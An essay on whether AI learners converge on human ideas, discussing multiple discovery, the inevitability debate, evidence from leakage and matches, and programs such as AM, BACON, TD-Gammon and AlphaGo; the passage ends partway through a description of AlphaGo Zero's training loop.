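# AI systems rediscovering human knowledge: do capable learners reach the same ideas?

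## What a rediscovery by a machine can and cannot show

Scientists often rediscover what other people found before them, and computer programs have done so since the 1970s. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, without seeing any human games, and came to play openings that human masters had worked out over centuries. This is some evidence that the game itself leads good players to those openings. A present-day chatbot, asked why there is no largest prime number, will usually give a proof that goes back to Euclid. This is hardly evidence about prime numbers, because the proof is in many textbooks and very probably appeared many times in the chatbot's training data.

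Such cases raise the question of whether capable learners reliably reach the same ideas. If they do, much of human knowledge depends little on who happened to find it. If they don't, much of what people know reflects their history and their senses, and a machine could match people at a task while doing it in a way no person would recognise.

### The terms of the test

A *rediscovery* happens when a system arrives at a result that people already had and that nobody gave it. AlphaZero's openings are rediscoveries, but the chatbot's proof probably isn't. *Convergence* is the tendency of separate learners working on the same problem to reach the same idea. Because convergence concerns what would happen over many tries, a single rediscovery can only be a small piece of evidence for it.

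An idea is *forced* if the problem itself leads almost any successful learner to it. It is *contingent* if a learner could have succeeded without it or with an equally good alternative. Guarding the king is forced in chess because checkmate loses the game. Every country needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but choosing the left is contingent because the right works equally well.

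*Independence* is the degree to which a learner reaches a result without help from those who already knew it. A student who finds a proof after the teacher suggests "try assuming the opposite" is partly independent. *Leakage* is the presence of the answer, or strong hints of it, in a system's training material, its instructions or the score it learns to raise. *Built-in assumptions* are what designers put into a system's structure, starting concepts or search rules before it learns anything. For example, a program that can write only formulas made of powers and products can find only laws of that form.

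Two learners can reach the same answer through different ideas. Suppose two pupils both write 391 for 17 times 23. One multiplied column by column, while the other noticed that the two numbers lie three below and three above 20, and subtracted 9 from 400. The answer alone doesn't show which method each pupil used. The method is even harder to identify with machines, because a program's output is easy to see but its method is often buried in millions of numbers.

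### How the machines learn

Most of the recent systems are *neural networks*. A neural network is a large mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the positions of the pieces on a board, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition, and produces other numbers, such as a rating for each possible move. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training consists of running an example through the network, measuring how far off the output is, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. One complete training from a random start is a *training run*, and the number that fixes the random start is its *seed*. Engineers can repeat the run with a different seed to get a second learner with the same design and training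 but a different starting point, which is impossible with a human scientist such as Newton.

In *self-play*, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, without human games. It becomes more likely to choose moves that tended to lead to wins and less likely to choose others, and its opponent improves along with it. Self-play prevents the most obvious kind of leakage, but the designers still influence what the program learns because they choose the network's structure, how the program looks ahead, and what counts as success.

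A *language model*, the kind of system inside a chatbot, is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Developers train it on a huge collection of books, web pages and computer code, and a network that predicts such text well also learns a great deal about its subjects. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which no text is meant to be in the training data. Later text can still get in, because an old book can come with a modern editor's introduction and a web page with an old date can contain later changes. When a cutoff does hold, it gives the model some independence from later work, which is the idea behind the proposal to train a model only on text from before relativity and see whether it reaches Einstein's theory.

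### Multiple discovery among people

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on a single inventor. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) lists Cook's theorem among its examples. The theorem is a founding result in the study of which problems are hard for computers. Stephen Cook published it in North America in 1971, and Leonid Levin published his own version in the Soviet Union two years later.

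The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". In a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, much of whose work remained unknown after his death. Other people still made the same discoveries, and the case is a good example because they are unlikely to have heard of his.

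People argued from such cases that a discovery must be explained by something the discoverers share: the knowledge of the time, its tools, and the problems everyone was working on. If the peculiar genius of one mind explained it, other minds should not keep making the same discovery. The newsletter *Measure for Measure* describes the resulting intuition that a result several researchers reach separately was in some sense bound to come and probably reflects something true. Kelly (2010) extended the idea to technology as a whole, arguing that if inventions converge, rewinding history and letting it run again should produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

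Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they cannot say how likely the discovery was. Merton also noted in passing that scientists have sometimes reached the same error independently. Independent agreement therefore does not prove that an idea is right, though it may reflect something in the problem, or in the scientists' shared training, that led them to the same idea.

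A more damaging reply came from statistics. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price asked his readers to imagine an orchard with 1,000 ripe apples and 1,000 blindfolded men, each of whom reaches up and picks at random. Some men will reach for an apple that another man has also chosen. Since there is on average one man per apple, the chance that exactly *k* men reach for a given apple is very nearly *e*⁻¹/*k*!, where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *k* (0! counts as 1). Statisticians call this a Poisson distribution, and for 1,000 apples it gives:

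| Men who choose the apple | Expected number of apples |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

So 632 apples are picked, and 264 of those, about 42 percent, are picked by more than one person. A historian who looked only at the picked apples would see many multiples, even though no apple was certain to be picked. Each had a 37 percent chance of staying on the tree. The 368 that stayed represent discoveries nobody made, so they can't appear in any list of multiples.

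If the model has 3,000 men, the expected number of untouched apples drops to about 50, and with 5,000 men it drops to about 7. At that point nearly every discovery is "inevitable", even though every man still picks at random and no discovery is more likely to be picked than another. The psychologist Dean Simonton developed the Poisson account further. He argued that chance would produce roughly the pattern seen in the historical lists, where pairs far outnumber triples and triples outnumber quadruples.

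Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four collections of discoveries: Merton's cases, 1,434 gathered by Simonton, 880 from a database of protein structures, and a set of their own. For their own set, they treated highly cited papers as rival versions of one discovery if they had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. In all four collections, a few discoveries had far more finders than a Poisson distribution allows, which counts against the idea that all discoveries are equally easy to make.

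Li and colleagues take the long tail as support for Merton's view that discoveries arise from their historical setting and are inevitable. But copying and shared hints would also produce a long tail, and they describe multiple discoveries as "not independent" in the heading of their own figure. For example, they treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 double-helix paper as an independent counterpart to James Watson and Francis Crick's, even though Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their model.

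How common multiples are depends on the field and the method of counting. The protein database allows a nearly complete count, because research teams deposit structures there confidentially before publishing them. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reports that two economists, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, used it to look for teams working on the same protein at the same time and found them for 2.9 percent of proteins. In Price's orchard, that rate would mean about six pickers for every hundred apples. The figure probably understates how often teams *could* have repeated each other, since a published structure gives the next team a reason to work on something else. Still, it is far lower than it would be if nearly every discovery had several finders.

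### Did science have to come out this way?

Philosophers have taken up the same problem without the counting. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking granted that people could have failed at science altogether. He asked whether, if the results of an investigation are correct, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least implicitly contain or imply the same results. Inevitabilists say yes and contingentists say no. Hacking deliberately left the question open, and considered it one of the few serious philosophical issues in the "science wars", the quarrels of the 1990s over how far society shapes scientific knowledge.

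One argument for inevitabilism is that nature is the same whatever people do, and science seems to be very sensitive to it. *Roads to the Inevitable?* treats nature, alongside thought and society, as a plausible candidate for what guides science to its results despite the accidents of history, and cites the physicist Steven Weinberg for the idea. Inevitabilists accept that the dates, order, notation and discoverers could all have been different. They claim only that people who build working radios must know, in some form, what our physicists know about electromagnetic waves, because the radios would not work without that knowledge.

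A contingentist can accept the point about the radios and still ask what else success requires. Inquirers choose their questions, their instruments and the concepts they use to record results, and different choices might have led to a body of knowledge that works equally well but contains different claims. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reworked a famous result of Kurt Gödel's, Church with a system for writing functions and Turing with an imaginary machine. *Is Science Inevitable?* concedes that Church's framework could have become the dominant one. In that case the result would still have been inevitable, but students would have learned a different picture of computation.

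*Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* asks whether the science of aliens, if it is as successful as ours, must look much like ours. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that aliens would at least share our arithmetic. The claim that alien science could differ is weaker than the claim that human science could have developed differently, because aliens may have other senses and needs. Machines fall between humans and aliens because they do not have our bodies, but people design them and wrote the text that many of them learn from.

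Inevitabilists standardly demand that contingentists "put up or shut up", meaning that they should produce a rival science as good as the real one or drop the claim that there could be one. Nobody can meet this demand for physics as a whole, since history has run only once. In *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, Aylward thinks contingentists should stop worrying about the demand because it treats inevitability as the default position. Aylward also thinks that nobody has to defend one answer for all of science, and that the question makes better sense case by case. *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013) likewise distinguishes kinds of contingency by which part of science is supposed to be contingent, in what way, and on what.

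When the learner is a machine, the demand for a working alternative to human knowledge is reasonable on a small scale. In a board game or a well-defined piece of arithmetic, researchers can rerun the learner with another seed or design and examine any alternative it finds. If a program wins with an opening no master recommends, that opening is such an alternative.

### Four explanations of a match

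When a machine reaches an idea that people already had, the problem may have required that idea, the answer may have leaked to the machine, or the designers may have built it in, sometimes without noticing. For example, a researcher who gives a program only the lengths of some pendulums and the times of their swings has already decided that the weight of the bob and the width of the swing can be left out. Someone in Galileo's position had to find that out. This is *hindsight framing*, which means posing a question in a way that only someone who knows the answer could have posed it.

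The fourth explanation is that the observer may have picked out the matches and ignored the rest. The statisticians Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) studied why coincidences impress people, and several of their reasons apply here. People remember hits better than misses and count near matches as exact ones. Some startling coincidences are also sure to occur when there are a great many chances for them, as there are when a strong game program's millions of moves are compared with the many patterns that human players have named.

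A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence a match provides. Suppose a learner has a 0.9 chance of matching the human idea if the problem forces that idea (even good learners sometimes fail), a 0.2 chance if the idea is contingent (one of several that would work), and a 0.99 chance if the answer leaked.

| If this is how things stand | Chance of a match | Chance of a miss |
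|---|---|---|
| The problem forces the idea | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The idea is contingent, with no leak | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The answer leaked | 0.99 | 0.01 |

We can compare two explanations by dividing the probability of the evidence under one by its probability under the other, then multiplying our prior odds by the result. A match favours "forced" over "contingent" by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, which is respectable evidence from a single run. Someone who had thought "contingent" three times as likely as "forced" should now favour "forced" by 3 to 2. Between "forced" and "leaked", the ratio is 0.9 to 0.99, so a match very slightly favours "leaked". The same is true of a built-in answer. An idea can be both forced and leaked, in which case the leak makes the match worthless as evidence that the idea was forced.

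More matches of the same kind will not solve this problem, because a leak would explain them too. It helps to remove the suspected leak and train the system again. The chance of a match stays at 0.9 if the idea is forced, but falls to 0.2 if the idea is contingent and the first match came from the leak. A second match would then again favor the idea being forced by 4.5 to 1.

Reporting only the matches also weakens the evidence, but this is harder to notice. Suppose an observer compares the program with people on ten separate contingent ideas, each with a 0.2 chance of matching, and reports only that there was a match. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If all ten ideas had been forced, it would have been practically 1. The evidence therefore falls from 4.5:1 to about 1.1:1, even though the observer's report is true. Fixing the list of ideas beforehand and publishing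 the misses avoids this problem.

Ten matching training runs of one design may be no stronger evidence than a single match. If the runs were independent, their ratios would multiply, and 4.5 to the tenth power is about 3.4 million. But they differ only in their seeds. They share the same training data, network layout and score to raise, and any of these may be what leads them all to the human answer. In the worst case, the design alone determines the result, so either all ten runs match or none does. The chances are then still 0.9 and 0.2, and ten matches give the same ratio as one, 4.5 to 1. Real cases will fall somewhere between 4.5 and 3.4 million, usually at an unknown point. Repeated seeds do establish that the result was not a fluke of the random start. Evidence about the problem itself has to come from learners that differ in more than their seeds, with other designs, other data and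 preferably other designers. Multiple discoveries by humans have the same weakness, since scientists who work far apart are, as Merton observed, responding to much the same social and intellectual forces.

A program's failure to rediscover a human idea can be more informative than a success. With the invented numbers, a miss favours "contingent" over "forced" by 8 to 1 and all but rules out a leak. But this depends on the 0.9, which assumed a learner able to solve the problem. A weak learner misses forced ideas too, so researchers should first check whether the program performs well at the task by some measure other than resemblance to people. The program may also have lacked the evidence, since even an able learner can't infer the moons of Jupiter from a record of the tides in one harbour. If a strong program had the evidence it needed and still does without the human idea, it has probably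 found an equally good alternative. Even then, the network may contain the idea in a form nobody has recognised, so researchers have to examine how the program gets its answers as well as the answers themselves.

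## Early programs that found counting, primes and Kepler's law

### Minsky's argument that simple searches reach arithmetic

Learners may be forced to the same idea because every alternative is far more complicated. Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that this is true of arithmetic, starting from an experiment he had run with his student Daniel Bobrow. They wrote down very small *Turing machines* one after another and watched what each did. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary computer with a tape of symbols and a table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For every calculation a modern computer can do, there is a Turing machine that can do it, so a list of all such tables is in effect a list of all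 possible programs.

Minsky and Bobrow found only a few kinds of behaviour in the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything more interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one. Minsky regarded this as the seed of counting. He thought machines that count in some other way would also turn up, but so much later that a growing mind would already have met the ordinary kind many times.

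His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials.
2. A mind that develops by trial therefore tries simple processes before complicated ones.
3. Nearly all of the simplest processes are useless, and the useful ones that resemble each other are identical.
4. Anything that resembles them without being identical is vastly more complicated.
5. So almost every developing mind will reach the same few ideas early on, arithmetic among them.

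Minsky claimed that simple, similar processes tend to be identical, and he called this the *sparseness principle*. He reasoned that a few rules can generate an enormous system of consequences, but there are far more possible systems than small sets of rules. If you change one consequence, usually no small set of rules produces the altered system. For example, if you leave the number 4 out of arithmetic and let 2 plus 2 be 5, then 5 has to be even, so 7 and 9 have to be even too. Once you have repaired everything, you have only renamed the old numbers. If you instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. This is the arithmetic of a six-hour clock, which doesn't work for counting sheep because two flocks together could come out smaller than either one.

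The experiment is weak evidence for the third step. In one common setup with two symbols, there are 64 Turing machines with one state, 20,736 with two and over 16 million with three, so a few thousand machines would not cover even the two-state ones. Also, a machine that lengthens a string is counting only if somebody reads the string as a number. Turing machines write symbols in a row, which makes lengthening a row easy, and a search through devices that compare shapes might well have found something else first. Minsky called his own arguments very weak, and he expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have all kinds of variants.

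Narens (1997) challenged the claim that arithmetic has no alternatives. He argued that a system could add, multiply and compare individual numbers, which he accepted as important for technology, without having the concept of the set of all natural numbers. Logicians know of one such system, the real numbers with only addition, multiplication and order. In it one can define 1, 2 or 3 individually, but no formula in those terms defines the set of whole numbers. Engineers who thought only in lengths might manage with this system. The example shows that an alternative exists, but not that a simple search would find it before finding counting.

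The philosopher Nicholas Rescher disagreed with the broader idea that aliens would think as we do. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he accepted that aliens would live in the same world as us and might develop a science. But he argued that it would not necessarily be the same as ours, because science comes from an interaction between nature and the inquirers, and both make an essential contribution. Aliens would therefore probably differ from us in what they studied, which concepts they used and how they stated their results. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he added that the inquirers' physical, biological and social make-up all matter, and that intelligent beings need not develop natural science at all.

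Minsky and Rescher can both be partly right, since counting is a much smaller thing than physics. They disagree mainly over what makes an idea simple. If simplicity depends only on the ideas themselves, every searcher will find the same ones first, but if it depends on the operations a mind starts with, a mind with other senses and needs will find different ideas easy. This is easier to study in a computer program, because its starting operations are written down.

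### AM's route from sets to prime numbers

Minsky's short list of references included one such program, AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM defined new mathematical concepts, collected examples of them and proposed conjectures, but it couldn't prove anything. According to Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), the program started with 115 concepts, which included sets, lists, equality and union but not numbers.

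Lenat also gave AM about 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for what to try next. One was to weaken a definition if almost nothing satisfied it. Others were to look at the inverse of an interesting function, or at the inputs that gave a function its most extreme values. The heuristics added tasks to a list, along with reasons for doing them, and AM used those reasons to rate each task. It repeatedly carried out the task with the highest rating, which usually produced new tasks.

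*Results* (1978), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, follows one run from task to task. AM tested pairs of objects for equality and found that very few were equal, so it tried weaker versions of the test. The original test counted two lists as equal if their first members were equal and the rest of one list equaled the rest of the other. One version AM produced dropped the second condition and checked only whether the first members were equal. Another dropped the first condition and checked only whether the two lists ran out at the same point, which means they had the same length.

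A procedure that Lenat called Canonize then looked for a standard form shared by all lists of the same length. It replaced every member with the symbol T, so any list of three things became T T T. Lenat renamed the collection of these strings "Numbers". AM applied its existing operations to them. Merging T T with T T T gave T T T T T, which is addition, and removing one T subtracted 1. AM reached multiplication by four routes, including repeated addition and pairing each member of one set with each member of another. This is a small case of convergence, although all four routes began with the same concepts and heuristics.

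The heuristic about inverses led AM from multiplication to the ways of splitting a number into factors, and then to its divisors. AM next looked at numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, and only the number 1 had exactly one. It found 24 examples with two divisors and 11 with three, such as 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49. All 11 were squares of numbers with exactly two divisors. This unexpected connection raised the rating of both groups, and Lenat renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

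AM went on to conjecture that every number can be broken down into primes in only one way, which is a basic theorem of arithmetic. It also reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have discussed since 1742. It also made mistakes, such as concluding that if several numbers multiply to give a perfect square, each must be a perfect square itself. For example, 2 times 8 is 16, which is a perfect square, but neither 2 nor 8 is.

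In his thesis, Lenat estimated that a run of AM ended with about 25 very good new concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 bad ones. He also described the printed run as better than average and perhaps the best overall, so readers have seen AM near its best. In a later summary, he credited AM with about 300 new concepts, half of them well known, but the thesis gave 300 as the final total, including the 115 he had put in.

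Lenat tested how much AM's discoveries depended on his settings. Each starting concept had a number for its worth, and he reset all of these numbers to 200. AM then took about three times as long to make each major discovery, but it made mostly the same discoveries in the same order and missed the same ones. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks also made it about three times slower. When he kept every proposed task on the list and had AM choose among them all at random, it became at least a hundred times slower. The route to primes therefore didn't depend on one particular set of priorities. But all of these runs shared the same concepts and heuristics, so, like repeated training runs with different seeds, they are weak evidence of what a different searcher would find.

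### How much of the answer Lenat had put in

The thesis chapter states that AM worked without help from its user, but the chapter's own record of the run shows that Lenat supplied good procedures for finding square roots, factoring numbers and finding divisors. AM already had the concept of a divisor and could slowly find some examples, but Lenat gave it the faster procedure shortly before the search that turned up primes.

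The step from lists to numbers raises a more serious difficulty. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, examined AM and partly rebuilt it while working on his own discovery program. He reported that AM used Canonize only once, to get from collections to numbers. Lenat had written that including guidance useful in only one situation would be unfair, and on Haase's account Canonize comes very close to that. It could recognise only a few ways of sorting lists into groups, and it couldn't work on the concepts it produced. Haase also thought that AM had made only strings of Ts, and that Lenat connected them with quantity by naming them "Numbers". Minsky's counting machines raise the same difficulty. But AM went on to do arithmetic with the strings, so they worked as numbers whatever they were called.

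Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, criticised the project as an example of a wider fault in AI research, where people built large, impressive programs without stating clearly how they worked. In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted under the same title, they warned that a researcher's written theory may not match the program in detail. The program's success then seems to support a theory that the program does not follow. This matters for the question of convergence because a short special-purpose procedure hidden among general rules could account for the whole result.

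One of AM's results suggests some independence from its author. Lenat counted a result about numbers with unusually many divisors among AM's few novel ideas. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers in 1915, so the concept at least was a rediscovery. Lenat probably didn't build the idea in on purpose, since he took it for a new one. But the heuristic that led to it, to look at extreme cases, came from human mathematics. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat later called heuristics "compiled hindsight", meaning they store what people learned from earlier successes and failures.

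AM never mastered remainders or raising to a power, and it never came close to discovering fractions. Lenat at first blamed the fixed set of heuristics, which became less useful as AM moved away from the concepts it had started with. He therefore began a second program, Eurisko, to discover new heuristics the way AM had discovered new concepts. This proved much harder than he expected, and by the time he wrote the paper *EURISKO* in 1983, he had another explanation for AM's success.

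AM stored its concepts as short programs in LISP, a programming language that works mainly with lists, and it created new concepts by making small changes to those programs. Lenat now thought this had worked only because LISP is closely related to mathematics. For example, deleting one part of the few lines of code that defined equality gave the concept of equal length. When Lenat made similar changes to heuristics written in LISP, the results were almost always useless. For Eurisko, he designed a new language in which small changes to a heuristic would more often make sense.

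Lenat and Brown developed this explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), which directly followed Ritchie and Hanna's article in the same journal issue. They gave the choice of representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories, and asked where the meaning of the discovered concepts lay. Their answer partly fits Minsky's argument, because they agree that arithmetic is only a few simple steps from operations on lists. But it also supports Rescher's point about the inquirer, because John McCarthy had designed LISP with the foundations of mathematics in mind, and AM began with the operations that he and Lenat had chosen.

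### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON looked for laws in tables of measurements. Pat Langley began it in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and other colleagues. Their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987), written with Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, describes several versions of the program. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, starts the history of computational discovery with this work. Three rules do most of the work in the simplest version:

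- If a quantity has nearly the same value in every row, propose that it is constant.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, calculate their product.

The best-known example is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. The table below uses modern values, with distance *D* in multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun and period *P* in years.

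| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.000 |

Distance (*D*) and period (*P*) rise together, so BACON calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That product rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies the two to get *D*³/*P*². The result is the same for every planet to within about 0.2 percent, which is Kepler's law that the cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is constant.

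The search is short because BACON, by multiplying and dividing *D* and *P*, can only produce terms of the form *D*ᵃ*P*ᵇ, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. A planet's period is proportional to *D* to the power 1.5, so such a term is constant only when *a* + 1.5*b* = 0. The simplest nonzero solution is *a* = 3 and *b* = −2.

Later versions could handle more variables by changing one at a time. For a gas, the program first found that pressure times volume is constant when the temperature and the amount of gas are fixed. It then treated that product as a new measurement and looked at how it changed with temperature and with the amount of gas. In this way it built the ideal gas law from several simple searches. People still had to decide which quantities to measure and which to hold fixed.

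David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected to this in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). They argued that deciding which features of a situation matter is a large part of scientific thinking, and that BACON's designers had done it beforehand. The program received only two columns of numbers, both relevant. Kepler was working with planetary positions in the sky, ideas about musical harmony and a theory that the five regular solids fitted between the planets' orbits. Researchers who train neural networks on orbits face a similar objection.

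The program's result depended heavily on the choice of columns in the table. If someone had entered each planet's closest distance to the Sun instead of its average distance, *D*³/*P*² would have been about 0.50 for Mercury and 0.98 for Venus, and the program would not have found its constant at the third step. "Average distance" here means half the length of the planet's elliptical (oval) orbit, and Kepler needed years of work to discover that the orbits were ellipses.

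Clean data also helped, though BACON could handle some error. Langley and colleagues ran the program on Giovanni Borelli's seventeenth-century measurements of Jupiter's four large moons, which also obey the law. Those measurements give *D*³/*P*² values of 58.1, 51.0, 53.6 and 53.9. The values differ from their average by up to 7 percent, so BACON treats them as constant only if its user allows errors that large. A very loose limit, however, would let it accept false laws.

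Simon regarded scientific discovery as ordinary problem-solving, a search through possibilities guided by heuristics. He and his colleagues offered BACON as a model of one part of science, finding a law in data, and expected other programs to model the other parts. With Deepak Kulkarni, for example, he built KEKADA, which chose experiments based on earlier results. On this view, BACON can still model the discovery of a law even though it started with a table, because Kepler also inherited much of his material. Copernicus had worked out the planets' relative distances, and Kepler improved them using Tycho Brahe's observations.

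Kepler's own history complicates both positions. He was already trying to relate the planets' distances to their periods in his first book, in 1596, but he found the law only in 1618. He had chosen the right two quantities himself and still took 22 years, although he did much else in that time. Perhaps it took him so long because he was looking for a physical or musical reason, whereas BACON searched only for a formula that fitted the data.

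### Giving people Kepler's numbers

Yulin Qin and Simon tested whether people could do what BACON did. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), they gave 14 university students the planets' distances and periods, without saying where the numbers came from or what the two variables were. The students had to find a formula connecting the variables while talking aloud into a tape recorder. The missing labels made it much harder for them to recall the law from a physics course.

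Four of the 14 students found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. The recordings showed that the students mostly tried different formulas and compared each one's predictions with the table. Those who succeeded used heuristics similar to BACON's, and the errors in one formula's predictions helped them choose the next. The others tended to try too few kinds of formula, often staying with straight lines or simple variations on them. Qin and Simon saw no creative process in the successful students that doesn't also appear in everyday problem-solving.

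With so few students, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. Even the lower figure would mean that the task doesn't require Kepler's ability. But most of these able students failed with only two columns to consider, so the law isn't obvious from the table. The students and BACON had an advantage over an astronomer looking at the sky because someone had already chosen a representation in which the answer was a few steps away. AM had the same advantage with its lists. A fairly simple search could then find the answer. These early cases are therefore evidence that searchers who start from similar representations converge, but they leave open whether different learners would choose those representations themselves.

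## Go: what self-taught programs relearned, dropped and missed

AM and BACON started from concepts and tables that people had chosen well. A program that learns a board game by self-play can start with only the positions of the pieces, the legal moves and the result of each finished game. When such a program reaches a human idea, it is harder to credit its designers with the discovery.

An early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) described versions that received only the number of checkers at each place on the board. After 200,000 games against itself, the best of these played at a strong intermediate level, and its weights had formed patterns that resembled features an expert might have designed. Later versions came close to the best human players, but they also received features that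 Tesauro had taken from expert knowledge, so some of their agreement with experts may have come from him. The program's disagreements with experts are more informative. For 30 years, nearly all experts had answered an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving one checker to a valuable spot where the opponent might hit it. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two checkers furthest from home more highly. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments, and soon almost everyone played that way. Tesauro mentions no similar change for the other 12 of the 15 possible opening rolls.

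### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes it from the board. If a group encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, the opponent can never fill both, so they can never capture the group. Under Chinese rules, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White usually gets 7.5 extra points for moving second.

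Territory is easiest to surround in the corners, where the edges of the board already close off two sides, so most games begin there. Over the centuries, players worked out *joseki*, standard corner sequences that give both sides an acceptable result. For example, if one player holds a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges, the opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point. The invader usually gets the corner, and the other player gets a wall of stones facing the centre.

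A *ladder* is a way of capturing stones by chasing them. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender adds a stone to get a second, and the attacker reduces it to one again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the defender loses the whole chain, but another of the defender's stones in its path can save it. Almost every move is forced, so beginners soon learn to predict the result by looking along the diagonal.

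### AlphaGo and move 37

DeepMind's two best-known Go programs learned in different ways, and people often confuse them. AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games at all. When AlphaGo plays a standard joseki (an established corner sequence), the obvious explanation is that it learned the sequence from human games, so its similarity to human play is almost no evidence that capable learners reach the same ideas independently.

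AlphaGo's most famous move was one that human players avoided. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played Black, and on move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit, and they normally made it on the fourth line. Making it on the fifth lets White take territory along the fourth, which most players thought was too much to give up for influence in the centre. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to answer, and he lost the game.

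David Silver, who led the project, later reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Someone choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have played it far more often. But the estimate came from a network trained on amateur games from an internet server, so it describes what those amateurs tend to do, and people may be capable of more. Lee's best move of the match, move 78 of the fourth game, received about the same estimate, and he won that game.

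When a program has learned from human games, its departures from human play are more informative than its matches. Training on those games biased AlphaGo towards familiar moves, and its search had to rate move 37 highly enough to overcome that bias. This is some evidence that human players avoided the fifth line out of habit rather than because the game requires it. We can infer little from it about what a program would do without human games, because AlphaGo's whole style of play had started from them.

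### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero removed the leak. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described how it started with random weights and repeated the following loop:

1. **The network proposes moves.** It takes in the current position and the seven before it. It gives a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates whether the current player will lose or win.
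2. **A search improves the proposal.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. The search spends more simulations on moves that lead to good positions.
3. **The program plays itself.** For the first 30 moves it chooses each move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it. This adds variety. After that it plays the move with the most simulations. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
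4. **The network learns from both.** Training shifts its probabilities towards the proportions from the search, and its values towards the actual results of the games.
5. **The new network has to win.** It plays 400 games against the best network so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent of them.

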